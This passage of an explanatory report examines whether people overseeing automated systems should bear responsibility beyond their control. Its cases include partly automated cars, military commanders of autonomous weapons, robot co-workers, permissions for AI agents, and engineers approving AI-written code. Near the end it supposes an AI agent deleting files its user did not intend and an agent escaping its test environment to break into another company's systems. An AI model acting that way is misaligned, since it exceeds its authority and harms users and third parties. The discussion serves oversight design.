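Both laws help only drivers whose cars qualify, and manufacturers have a lot of influence over which ones do. A car can pass the British test only if its manufacturer designed it to be able to travel without anyone monitoring it. If the company says the system needs constant supervision, the car stays outside the scheme and the driver keeps the whole duty, however much of the driving the car does.

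Britain also restricts how companies market automated and other vehicles, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Such rules can stop a company from calling a Level 2 system self-driving, the problem California's regulator had with Tesla. But they do little to stop a company from describing a very capable system as mere assistance so that the driver stays responsible.

Some manufacturers have offered to take responsibility. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving autonomously. A promise like this could help a driver who is being sued, but it wouldn't stop a prosecution. The declaration that German law requires from Level 3 manufacturers only confirms that the car meets the technical conditions, so it doesn't amount to accepting liability.

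Two manufacturers had approval for Level 3 systems in Germany. Mercedes-Benz's system could drive at up to 95 km/h, but at that speed only in the right-hand motorway lane behind another vehicle. BMW's was limited to 60 km/h. Each cost about €6,000 extra. In early 2026 both companies announced they were dropping Level 3 from their new models and concentrating on Level 2. The reported reasons were high costs and weak demand, not liability, so their decisions are not evidence that manufacturers choose Level 2 to avoid blame.

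Whatever the reason, Mercedes-Benz is now concentrating on a Level 2 system for city traffic and country roads, which drives in more places than its Level 3 system did. Drivers will do less of the driving on these roads but will still be fully responsible for supervising the system.

Lawmakers could base the driver's duty on what a system leads people to do rather than on the manufacturer's label. For example, before approving a Level 2 system for sale, a regulator could test whether ordinary drivers can supervise it for an hour. If drivers could not, the manufacturer would have to improve the monitoring, limit where the system works or take over the duty. Requiring every capable system to be classified as Level 3 would be worse, because drivers would look away from the road in cars that still needed them to watch it.

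## May responsibility rightly exceed control?

Under German law, a car's keeper must pay for a crash even when nobody was careless. This seems tolerable because somebody has to bear the loss and the keeper can insure against it, but imprisoning the keeper for the same crash would seem deeply unjust. The keeper has equally little control in both cases, but paying and going to prison are different kinds of responsibility, and the word "responsibility" in the consistency rule covers both.

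### Hart's four senses

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of "responsibility". A ship's captain can illustrate all of them:

- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. The captain is responsible for the passengers' safety.
- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. If the ship sinks, the captain may be responsible for the loss, but so may a storm.
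- Liability responsibility means having to take the blame, the punishment or the bill.
- Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand a situation, reason about it and control one's own conduct. A delirious captain lacks it.

The consistency rule holds for role responsibility if the role consists of things a person can do. "Responsible for the passengers' safety" sounds like a guarantee, which no captain could honour because a freak wave can sink a well-run ship. But a competent captain can fulfil a duty to check the hull, post a lookout and avoid the worst weather. Flemisch and colleagues meant their ordering for duties of this kind.

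The rule that responsibility should not exceed control does not apply to causal responsibility, which is a matter of fact rather than design. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel and crashes has caused the crash without having any control over it.

Capacity in Hart's sense is a kind of ability, but it demands less than the ability in the consistency rule, so the rule still has something to limit. In the last second before the crash, the motorway driver is a sane adult with full capacity but cannot stop the car.

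The disagreement is about liability, which includes payment as well as blame and punishment. A good reason to limit blame may not be a reason to limit payment.

### Why blame seems to require control

According to the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, people have a duty only if they can fulfil it. If nobody can watch an uneventful road closely for forty minutes, no driver has a duty to do so, even if the manual requires it. The principle also limits blame indirectly, because blame usually follows from failing in a duty.

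Many philosophers also hold that blame requires control. As *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes this view, people are morally responsible for an event only if they were in some sense in control of whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it could result from what they did. Philosophers disagree about what control involves. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the behaviour came from psychological mechanisms that are the person's own and respond to moral reasons. Harry Frankfurt required that people act on desires they want to have.

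As Goetze summarises them, these accounts concern control over one's own conduct. A driver who brakes the moment a truck appears has that control but can still hit the truck. The consistency rule also requires the operator to have control over the result, which depends on the machine, the road and the time available. Most of the disputed cases depend on this added requirement.

Blame also loses much of its point without control. Goetze gives it two purposes besides venting anger: to make wrongdoers see that they behaved badly and to make them do better next time. A driver who did everything possible in the final second has no bad behaviour to recognise and nothing to improve. Resentment and rebuke would still hurt the driver without serving either purpose.

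### Frankfurt's cases and moral luck

Frankfurt famously challenged the idea that people are to blame only for what they could have avoided. In his examples, someone does a bad thing for their own reasons. Unknown to them, a neuroscientist is standing by to make them do it if they hesitate. They could not have avoided doing it, but they seem fully to blame because the neuroscientist never had to step in.

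An angry driver might deliberately steer into a cyclist, unaware that a fault in the lane-keeping system would have sent the car into the cyclist anyway. The driver is still to blame for the collision despite being unable to prevent it, so blame does not always require the ability to prevent the harm.

Most operators in accidents with automation differ from the people in Frankfurt's examples because they are blamed for something they failed to do. Suppose a driver sees the truck and spitefully decides not to brake, not knowing that the brakes have failed. The driver is to blame for not trying, but it is hard to blame them for the crash, which braking would not have prevented. Frankfurt's examples show that the rule needs an exception for people who cause harm deliberately, but it still largely protects supervisors who step in too late.

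Thomas Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases in which people judge someone morally for something that depends partly on factors outside that person's control. Two drivers glance at their phones for the same three seconds on similar roads. One gets home, and the other kills a child who has stepped off the kerb. The second driver faces far more blame and probably a trial, although both drivers exercised the same control and were equally careless.

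Nagel thought the problem went well beyond results. Luck also affects the situations people face and the characters they have, so a control condition applied without exceptions might leave almost nothing to blame anyone for. Defenders of the condition can reply that the two drivers are equally blameworthy as people, but one has more to answer for. This keeps the degree of blame within the limits of control. Defenders must then say that courts and onlookers are wrong to condemn the second driver more severely, or have some reason other than desert for doing so.

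Automation makes the problem sharper because it rarely fails. A driver can supervise badly on a hundred trips without consequence, then do the same on the trip when the car fails to detect a truck.

Bernard Williams, who wrote about moral luck at the same time as Nagel, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought that the driver would and should feel what he called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on. The example suggests that causing harm can call for a response from someone who is not to blame. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2011) agrees that agent-regret is often appropriate but thinks Williams drew the wrong conclusion from it. Enoch separates being responsible from taking responsibility.

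### Captains and commanders

A familiar example of responsibility without control is the ship's captain who answers for a collision that happened while he or she slept. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, say that the terms of the office allow others to blame the captain for what the officers did, even if nobody can trace a clear causal chain. On their account, the captain agreed to this by accepting the post.

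A captain who is asleep during an accident has usually still had some control over it, through training the crew, choosing who keeps watch and leaving orders about when to be woken. If the captain did any of this carelessly, that is enough to explain the blame. A captain who did it all well still owes the owners and passengers an account of what happened, and may lose the command because the owners no longer trust the ship's management, but neither requires anyone to think the captain did wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board makes a similar distinction when it excuses an airline captain who reasonably relied on a colleague.

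Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes their forces commit, but only if they had effective control of those forces and the crimes resulted from their failure to exercise it properly. They must also have failed to take reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish the crimes, and they are responsible only if they knew about the crimes or should have known in the circumstances. The knowledge condition is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes.

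Article 28's conditions include everything the consistency rule requires. A commander whose troops had stopped obeying, or who had no means of learning what they were doing, would not meet them. The article therefore punishes people for not using the control they had.

The doctrine is still severe in another way, because commanders can be liable for foreseeable violations by their subordinates even without evidence that they shared the subordinates' guilty state of mind (Jenks and Roff 2022, *AI Enabled Weapons*). A commander may have been careless about a massacre that the troops intended. One can object that a conviction tied to the massacre overstates the commander's wrong, but this objection is about proportion, since the commander did have control.

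Jenks and Roff argue that the doctrine will have to change as armies adopt autonomous weapons. One difficulty is that Article 28 depends on a crime by the forces, and software that fires on surrendering soldiers has no criminal intent. The remaining question is whether the commander was at fault in deploying it. The *Responsible AI Symposium*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, describes a possible double standard. People accept some uncertainty when humans decide in the "fog of war", but a US principle on responsibility for AI appears not to allow for it when AI is involved.

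Commanders also delegate decisions without giving up responsibility for them. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026) describes US Air Force doctrine that moves decisions closer to the fighting "without eroding command responsibility". Pritchett made the same point about pilots and their automation. Such delegation is consistent with the rule if the commander remains responsible for delegating well, which means choosing capable subordinates, making the purpose clear and stepping in when reports show trouble. It breaks the rule if the commander also takes the blame for each subordinate's choices.

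### Parents and owners

Goetze gives an example of responsibility for somebody else's behaviour. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. People expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even if nobody thinks bad parenting caused the incident. If the parents only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

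Goetze explains this by what he calls moral entanglement. Parents have shaped their child, but nobody can say exactly how much of the child's behaviour comes from them. In his view, this uncertainty about where one person's agency ends and another's begins gives the parents a reason to take responsibility. He argues that computing professionals are similarly entangled with the systems they build, so they should answer for the harm those systems cause, even when they are not to blame, and are entitled to some credit for the good.

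Uncertainty is a weak basis for taking responsibility, because sometimes there are facts that we just don't know yet. If an investigation showed that a car crashed because an engineer had skipped a test, the engineer would be to blame in the ordinary way. If it showed that an engineer's work had no bearing on the crash, the reason to take responsibility would seem to disappear along with the uncertainty. Goetze's lorry driver is a better example, because his part in the death is clear and he still has something to do about it. The parent and the driver both have duties to apologise, explain and put things right, even if they did nothing wrong.

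The best argument for an owner's strict liability, like that of a car's keeper under German law, is that the financial loss already exists and someone must bear it. If the keeper does not pay, the victim does, and the victim usually had even less control and got no benefit from the car. This argument does not extend to blame, because a crash can be nobody's fault.

This argument does not justify making every operator pay. If the Israeli cheese factory deducted the price of the ruined milk from the operator's wages, the loss would move from the company to the worker. Unlike the worker, the company profits from the automation and can spread the cost over thousands of correct alerts.

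Strict criminal liability, under which courts convict without proof of fault, needs a stronger defence. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, notes that it normally covers minor regulatory offences with little stigma, and usually burdens those who gain most from the dangerous activity. Convicting a commander for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous weapon meets neither condition. Goetze adds that strict liability cannot settle the moral question, because it sets blame aside.

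### Accepting blame in advance

Some philosophers think people can make themselves responsible for things they do not control just by agreeing to it. The idea grew out of a debate about imaginary military robots that choose their own goals but cannot suffer. Robert Sparrow argued that if such a robot shot surrendering soldiers, punishing it would be pointless and blaming a human who had not controlled it would be unfair. He concluded that armies should not use these robots, because nobody could be responsible for such killings. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

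Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's premises but propose a way to fill the responsibility gap. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a general or president would accept in advance the blame and any punishment for whatever the robots did, in return for the prestige of high office. Anyone could refuse, and if nobody agreed, the robots should stay in storage. In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) describes a similar proposal by Taddeo and Blanchard, which would allow autonomous weapons only if some human accepted responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could foresee.

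Kiener rejects the proposal with two dilemmas. Blame is fitting only if the person is at fault. If the commander was at fault in using the robots, her signature is unnecessary, because others may blame her anyway. If she was not, it is useless, because signing cannot make blame fitting, just as people cannot make themselves deserve hatred by announcing that they do.

His other dilemma concerns punishment without blame. Strict liability would be less unfair if commanders could choose whether to accept it. But a commander who decides once, on taking the post, cannot foresee what harm she may have to answer for. She would have more control if she decided case by case, but she could then decline whenever things went badly, which would reopen the gap.

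Kiener is right that a signature cannot create guilt, but it can still be useful as evidence. A commander who has signed a statement that the robots may disobey orders cannot later claim she did not know the risk, which makes it easier to prove fault if deploying them was reckless. The prospect of signing may also make her test them more carefully, as Champagne and Tonkens hope. These benefits depend on whether she has some control over testing and deployment. They would disappear if an army asked a junior officer to sign for a system that headquarters had already switched on.

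The proposal also has little bearing on drivers and pilots. Champagne and Tonkens set aside the robots of their time because humans could be held responsible for programming or activating them. A Level 2 car does not choose its own goals, so responsibility depends on whether the driver could supervise it and whether the maker should have sold it.

### Taking responsibility afterwards

Enoch argues that people can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for things they would otherwise not be responsible for, such as their child's actions or the unforeseen effects of their own. He adds that they may even have a duty to do so. Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, says that "taking responsibility" can mean accepting fault, assuming obligations or fulfilling them. Someone who was not at fault can honestly do only the last two.

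Kiener defends a power of this narrower kind, by which people can make themselves answerable for harm. They then owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, follow-up care and steps to prevent a repetition. He compares this with promising, which gives other people a claim on someone's conduct that they have good reason to want. Victims likewise have reason to want somebody who owes them an answer, because otherwise their case is handled only as an insurance claim. A stranger who claimed responsibility for a robot surgeon's mistake would only insult the patient, so Kiener limits the power to people who helped to develop or use the system.

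One objection is that victims need an explanation whether or not anyone volunteers, so taking responsibility adds nothing. Kiener replies that needing an explanation does not by itself mean that someone owes it, and that an apology makes sense only from someone who is responsible. Another objection is that volunteers may not come forward. He concedes that taking responsibility may only narrow the responsibility gap, but suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is easier to defend than compulsory blame because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than being blamed.

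In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener later went further and argued that many people are answerable without volunteering to be, namely those who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it. This includes the lorry driver, even though he did everything his duty required. He may only need to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Saying so assures the family that he took their child's life seriously.

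Kiener argues that harm by AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. In one of his examples, an engineer writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a gap in the fog, and the car's owner fits fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car crashes, but neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that both people owe the victims an answer, because the engineer's part in the crash does not cancel the owner's. A smaller part may weaken the duty to answer, but a person is either answerable or not.

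Answerability can help operators. The cheese-factory worker who has to explain the ruined milk can point out that the sensor was wrong and that checking every alert would have cost more than it saved. Investigators who heard this would learn something about the design.

Other people may not keep answerability separate from blame, since participants in the vignette studies hardly separated blame from cause. If the public hears "the driver is answerable" as "the driver did it", a duty to explain could turn the operator into the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Drivers may also have legal reasons to stay silent, because an apology can look like an admission. The distinction between answerability and blame is philosophically sound, but it needs protection in practice, such as inquiries whose findings cannot be used to punish the people who gave evidence.

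### Pay, consent and the earlier choice

Paying someone can make it fair to give them a heavy duty or a financial risk, but it cannot make them guilty. Suppose a carmaker paid a man €1 million a year to accept the blame for every crash its software caused. People might reasonably expect him to answer letters from victims and appear at hearings, but nobody would think he had done wrong when a car crashed.

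Champagne and Tonkens compare the commander with a patient who consents to surgery and so takes on some responsibility for its risks. But the patient consents to risks to their own body, and so gives up the right to complain about them. The commander's agreement only removes her complaint about being held responsible. It does nothing for the civilians, who did not consent, and it does not make an unforeseeable malfunction her wrongdoing.

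The power to refuse matters more, because people who can refuse have some control over whether the harm can occur. People who refuse often suffer for it. The factory worker may lose a job, and a commander faces a moral burden as well. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that refusing to use AI may also leave a commander with dirty hands if the AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. Leaving responsibility to volunteers can also be unfair. Mason (2023) warns in *Pitfalls of Being in the World* that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort how ready people are to take responsibility, so the most willing volunteers may be those who have learned to expect blame.

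A person who lacked control at the time of the harm may have had it earlier, when making a choice that led to the harm. The drunk driver could not steer properly but could have stayed at home. Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues reasoned this way when they said that the driver of a partially automated car had chosen to use it. But the lorry driver also chose to drive that day, and that doesn't make him guilty. An earlier choice makes someone responsible only if it was a bad one given what they knew or should have known, and they had a reasonable alternative.

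Applied to operators, this gives different answers:

| Operator | Earlier choice | Does it supply the missing control? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in Mountain View | Used Autopilot on a road where he had seen it steer wrongly | Largely, since he knew of the fault and could have steered himself |
| Motorway driver, first long trip | Switched on a system sold as safe under supervision | Only partly, since the maker knows far more about how attention fades |
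| Lion Air pilots | Accepted a flight in an aircraft with MCAS | No, since their manuals did not describe it |
| Commander of an autonomous weapon | Chose the weapon, the place and the time | Yes, if reliable tests showed how it behaves there |

Some military writers want to base responsibility deliberately on the earlier choice. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* notes that human approval of each attack assumes a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. It proposes shifting the commander's responsibility to choosing the system and marking the areas where it may operate, and allowing more autonomy only to certified systems and for limited periods. This follows the consistency rule because a commander can still fulfil these duties. The philosopher Himmelreich likewise argues that commanders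 have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for what the weapons do. The proposal depends on sound certification, because a commander who marks an area using poor tests has the authority to choose but little ability to choose well.

### Three readings of the rule

The cases support different readings of the consistency rule, which give the motorway driver different protection.

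| Reading | What the driver may owe for harm beyond their control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The rule limits blame | An explanation, help and perhaps money, but no guilt | Moral luck, and a public that runs blame and answerability together |
| The rule limits all responsibility | Nothing | Victims bear losses alone, and the lorry driver may walk away |
| The rule is a duty on designers and lawmakers | Whatever the law and morality require on other grounds | It does not say how to treat operators once a bad design is in use |

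The simplest reading limits all responsibility to what a person controls, which would stop companies from shifting costs to operators and calling it answerability. But on this reading, the keeper's insurance and the parents' apology would be wrong along with the unjust conviction. The lorry driver's case also counts against it, unless one thinks he owes the child's family nothing.

Limiting blame fits these cases best. It leaves room for the duties that Kiener and Goetze describe, and Article 28 is largely consistent with this limit. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), also considers each form of responsibility separately, and finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility but none in culpability.

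Reading the rule as addressed to designers comes closest to Flemisch and colleagues' purpose in writing it. A carmaker can break the rule by giving drivers a duty they cannot fulfil, even if no crash ever happens. A driver can still be at fault despite such a breach, for example by reading email when watching the road was still easy. But this reading depends on a claim about blame. Designers should not assign impossible duties mainly because people will blame operators for failing in them, and that is only wrong if blame should not exceed control. The inequalities set out earlier therefore work best as a limit on the duties that designers assign and on the blame that follows from them. Who pays and who explains should depend on other things, such as who profits, who can insure and who knows what happened.

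## How is the rule used to design teams of people and AI systems?

If the consistency rule limits the duties that designers may assign, they need to apply it while dividing up the work. Researchers have tried this with hiring software, factory robots, military drones and AI agents that write code.

### The rule as a property of AI systems

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues start from meaningful human control, the idea that people should stay in control of what humans and AI do together, and so remain morally responsible for it. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons. They list four properties that a system needs:

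- It operates only in situations where its use is morally acceptable as well as technically possible.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits.
- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Anyone can trace what the AI does to decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them.

The third property is the consistency rule. On the view that only humans carry responsibility, a designer has to find a person who is responsible for whatever the AI is able and allowed to do.

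One example is a company that screens job applicants by video. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software uses their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to score them on traits such as creativity. The developers trained the software on interviews with current employees and those employees' annual evaluations. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists the applicants who reach it. Neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

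A manager at this company has the authority to change the passing score and decide whom to hire, but can't tell whether a low score came from a poor answer or a flat tone of voice. If past evaluations favoured one group of employees, the software may favour similar applicants, and nothing on the manager's screen would show it. The manager would still be held responsible for a discriminatory rejection.

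To fix this, the employer, applicants and developers would need to agree on what competence means for the job, because a word like "creativity" means different things in different jobs. The software would then explain each score in those terms, and the manager would take a real part in the assessment. The employer would record decisions such as the choice of training data and the passing score. An investigator could then trace an unfair rejection to the manager who set the score or to the people who chose the data.

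These repairs cost money. The employer bought the software to avoid paying screening staff, and every interview a manager watches reduces that saving. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also cannot say how much of each property is enough. A manager who watches one interview in ten is better placed than one who watches none, but it is unclear whether that makes the manager answerable for the other nine.

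### Calculating the gap in ability

Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, put numbers on ability. They use IMBA, a German method for matching people with disabilities to jobs, which scores a person's capabilities and a job's requirements on the same scale. For each capability, they calculate

gap = what the task requires − what the team can do together

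A positive gap means the team falls short, and a negative one means it has capacity to spare. How the partners' abilities combine depends on the capability. Lifting forces add up, so two weak partners can lift a heavy box together, but reaches don't, so at least one partner has to be able to reach the object alone. The table uses invented scores for a task that requires 4.

| Capability | Human | Robot | Most the team can do | Gap |
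|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Reaching | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reaching, with a longer robot arm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

This corrects a weakness in the percentages that Flemisch and colleagues used for the whole control task. In the second row, the two scores add up to more than the task requires, yet neither partner can reach the object.

The designer then looks for a division of work that closes the gap. For the lifting task, the human could supply 3 and the robot 1, or each could supply 2. Mandischer and colleagues lean towards giving the human as much of the work as possible, because they think it helps motivation. If the partners cannot close a gap directly, the designer can change the task so that it relies on another capability.

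They tried this with one worker, a paraplegic man who had to fetch a part from the limit of his reach and screw it onto another. Working alone, he propped himself up with one arm and stretched far across the table with the other. When a robot brought the part within arm's reach, his posture improved, but he disliked the help because it made the job too easy. He liked having the robot position the screw, though, because his fingers could not grip it well and dropping it had embarrassed him.

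Mandischer and colleagues expect that the robot will usually decide how to divide the work, because it usually has more spare capacity. In this report's terms, the robot would have most or all of the change authority. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Flemisch and colleagues' theory, and leave open what it means for responsibility.

The consistency rule suggests a partial answer if lifting a box and dividing the work count as separate tasks. A robot may be strong enough to lift the box but unable to judge how much a particular worker can do or wants to do. Even the researchers misjudged this in the trial. If a robot chose a division that strained the worker's back, responsibility should fall not on the worker but on the employer or the robot's maker, depending on who set up the robot to make that choice.

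### Deciding before or during the mission

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, offer reusable plans, called team design patterns, for dividing tasks. They reserve moral decisions for people, meaning any decision that affects values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out such a decision but not make it.

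The main example is a drone surveying an area where civilians may appear. Flying low gives a better view, but flying high protects people's privacy. In one pattern, a person watches the drone's video and takes over when civilians appear. This person has the same problem as the motorway driver, who must stay alert for something that rarely happens.

In another pattern, the person decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians. The person has time to think, but less information about what the drone will meet. In a third pattern, the drone recognises a morally sensitive situation and hands the decision to a person. This resembles a Level 3 car's request to intervene, and it fails if the drone doesn't detect the civilians or asks too late.

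Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible before a mission and keeping control during it for late changes. They already see something similar in the Goalkeeper, a naval gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, but only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

They also had eight soldiers work with unarmed, dog-shaped robots in a virtual mission set after an explosion in a block of flats. Some soldiers wanted control but didn't want to approve many of the robots' actions. Participants also felt less in control when they couldn't tell what a robot out of sight was doing. These wishes conflict, since reports from the robot inform the soldier but also take up attention.

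Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose marking a description of the system with decision points, where someone or something chooses between actions, and responsibility points, where the consequences of those choices are identified. In the hiring system, setting the passing score would be a decision point. If the manager never learns anything about the rejected applicants, no responsibility point follows that decision, and the manager cannot find out whether the score was badly chosen.

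Such a map also has to include the work that the AI creates. Baber, Salmon and Waterson, in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, give the example of an AI that schedules road maintenance. Highway engineers may need a new role confirming its schedules, and if nobody makes time for that role, they will have the duty without the ability to fulfil it.

### Handing tasks to AI agents

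AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, often with access to files, accounts and other software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegating to them as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. If only humans carry responsibility, this transfer cannot be complete, which is the limit Pritchett described for autopilots.

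Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend stricter limits on an AI agent's authority for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. They also borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and argue that designers must establish how many agents one person can reliably oversee.

*Human-controllable AI* by Liu and Xu (2025) recommends grading authority by risk. AI could decide low-risk matters alone, propose decisions on moderate ones under supervision, and only support people on high-risk ones. This puts a person in charge where mistakes matter most, but it doesn't ensure that the person can spot them. Liu and Xu also say that a person's correction must take effect. If a doctor rejects an AI's diagnosis, for example, the system must use the doctor's instead.

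Other proposals build limits on authority into software. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists permissions that apply only under certain conditions, expire after a set time, need several people's approval, or limit how far one agent may pass work to others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds a digital record that ties each agent to a responsible human owner, who can withdraw its permissions early. For example, a company might let an agent fix bugs in one program until Friday, pass work to at most one other agent, and access customer data only if two engineers agree.

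These limits define what the agent may do and who is responsible for it, but they don't give the owner the ability to control it. Someone who owns fifty agents may not know what most of them are doing. A named owner could then become the moral crumple zone that Elish described, and the digital record would make it easier to find someone to blame.

Agents can also stay within their permissions and still do something their users did not want. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents interpret vague instructions, which gives them more discretion over how to do a task. For example, if an engineer tells an agent to delete old test files, the agent might delete some that a colleague still uses, which its permissions allow but the engineer would not have approved.

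An agent may also exceed its written limits. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's test environment and breaks into another company's systems. Nobody gave the agent authority to do this, but the people running the test would be responsible for it. The rule therefore has to cover the duty to enforce an agent's limits, and the people with that duty need the means to do it.

### An engineer who approves AI-written code

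At many software companies, an engineer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague reviews the change before it goes in. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to this arrangement at a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

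The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

Human reviewers looked at about 68% of pull requests, down from about 89%, and wrote comments on about 21%, down from about 39%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives the change in the amount of reviewing.

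| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 150 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 100 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra work went into quick approvals or to automated reviewers.

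An engineer at such a company might have time to review ten changes a week properly but now receive twenty. She has the authority to reject any change. But if she holds ten back, she delays colleagues who have a target to meet, and if she approves those ten unread, she is responsible for code she doesn't know. This is close to the double-bind that Woods described for users of expert systems. If she approves whatever the automated reviewer has passed, her contribution to the decision is also zero by Douer and Meyer's measure.

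A careful reviewer may find nothing to criticise, so an approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures could miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. They studied one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so reviewers elsewhere may face a smaller increase.

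AI review may not remove the difficulty of handling large amounts of code. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that it does. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but 89% also checked whether comments written by AI were valid.

Under the consistency rule, the company must add reviewers so that the engineer has enough time, accept fewer changes, or stop asking her to approve every change. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer review. Late in the study, the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. Whoever writes a policy for automatic approval should be responsible for the changes it allows, and has more time to consider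 the risks than an engineer with twenty changes waiting.

### Does designing by the rule work?

None of these works tests whether teams that follow the consistency rule perform better than teams that break it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their properties through structured discussion among researchers from several fields. Mandischer and colleagues ran a trial with one participant, and van Diggelen and colleagues ran one with eight, but neither trial compared a consistent design with an inconsistent one. The study by He and colleagues measured what happened when reviewers' workload exceeded their capacity, but not who got the blame for faulty code.

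*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing designs. In a pilot study, participants flew a simulated combat mission without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that recommended when it should take over. Average performance scores were 64%, 81% and 89%, and reported workload fell slightly from each condition to the next. But the protocol lists the conditions in the same order in both rounds, with the same mission each time, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants could also refuse the AI's help and remained in charge in all three conditions, so the study did not vary how well responsibility matched authority or ability.

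Some evidence may even favour breaking the rule. Mandischer and colleagues cite research by Fügener and colleagues in which human-AI teams did better when the AI decided who should do what. An AI may be better at dividing the work even if no one is well placed to answer for how it does so. In that case, the best-performing team could differ from the one with the fairest duties.

These works contain no direct test of fairness either. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study blamed drivers mainly for failing in a duty and took little account of whether the drivers could fulfil it. If people judge operators of AI systems the same way, removing an impossible duty at the design stage should protect operators better than explaining afterwards that it was impossible.

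### A checklist for designers

1. **Find the person behind each task.** Write down who answers for everything the AI can and may do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that this must always be a human.
2. **Map choices and their consequences.** Mark where people or machines make decisions and where someone finds out the results, as Waterson and colleagues propose.
3. **Compare abilities one at a time.** Use the method of Mandischer and colleagues to check whether the partners' abilities add up or whether one of them must be able to do the task alone.
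4. **Add the new work.** Include the checking and coordinating that the AI creates in somebody's job, following Baber and colleagues.
5. **Decide early where possible.** van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling moral questions beforehand and giving people enough time and information for those that remain.
6. **Equip the overseer.** Provide the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems at work.
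7. **Test the override.** Correct the AI and confirm that the system uses the correction, a condition set by Liu and Xu.
8. **Limit each agent's permissions.** Set conditions, an expiry date and a limit on passing work to other agents, using the types in *Overlaying Governance*. Name an owner who can withdraw the permissions, as in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*
9. **Be stricter where mistakes are permanent.** Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter limits for actions that nobody can undo.
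10. **Count the reviews.** Compare the number of decisions each person must approve with the number they can examine properly, and set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, as He and colleagues advise.
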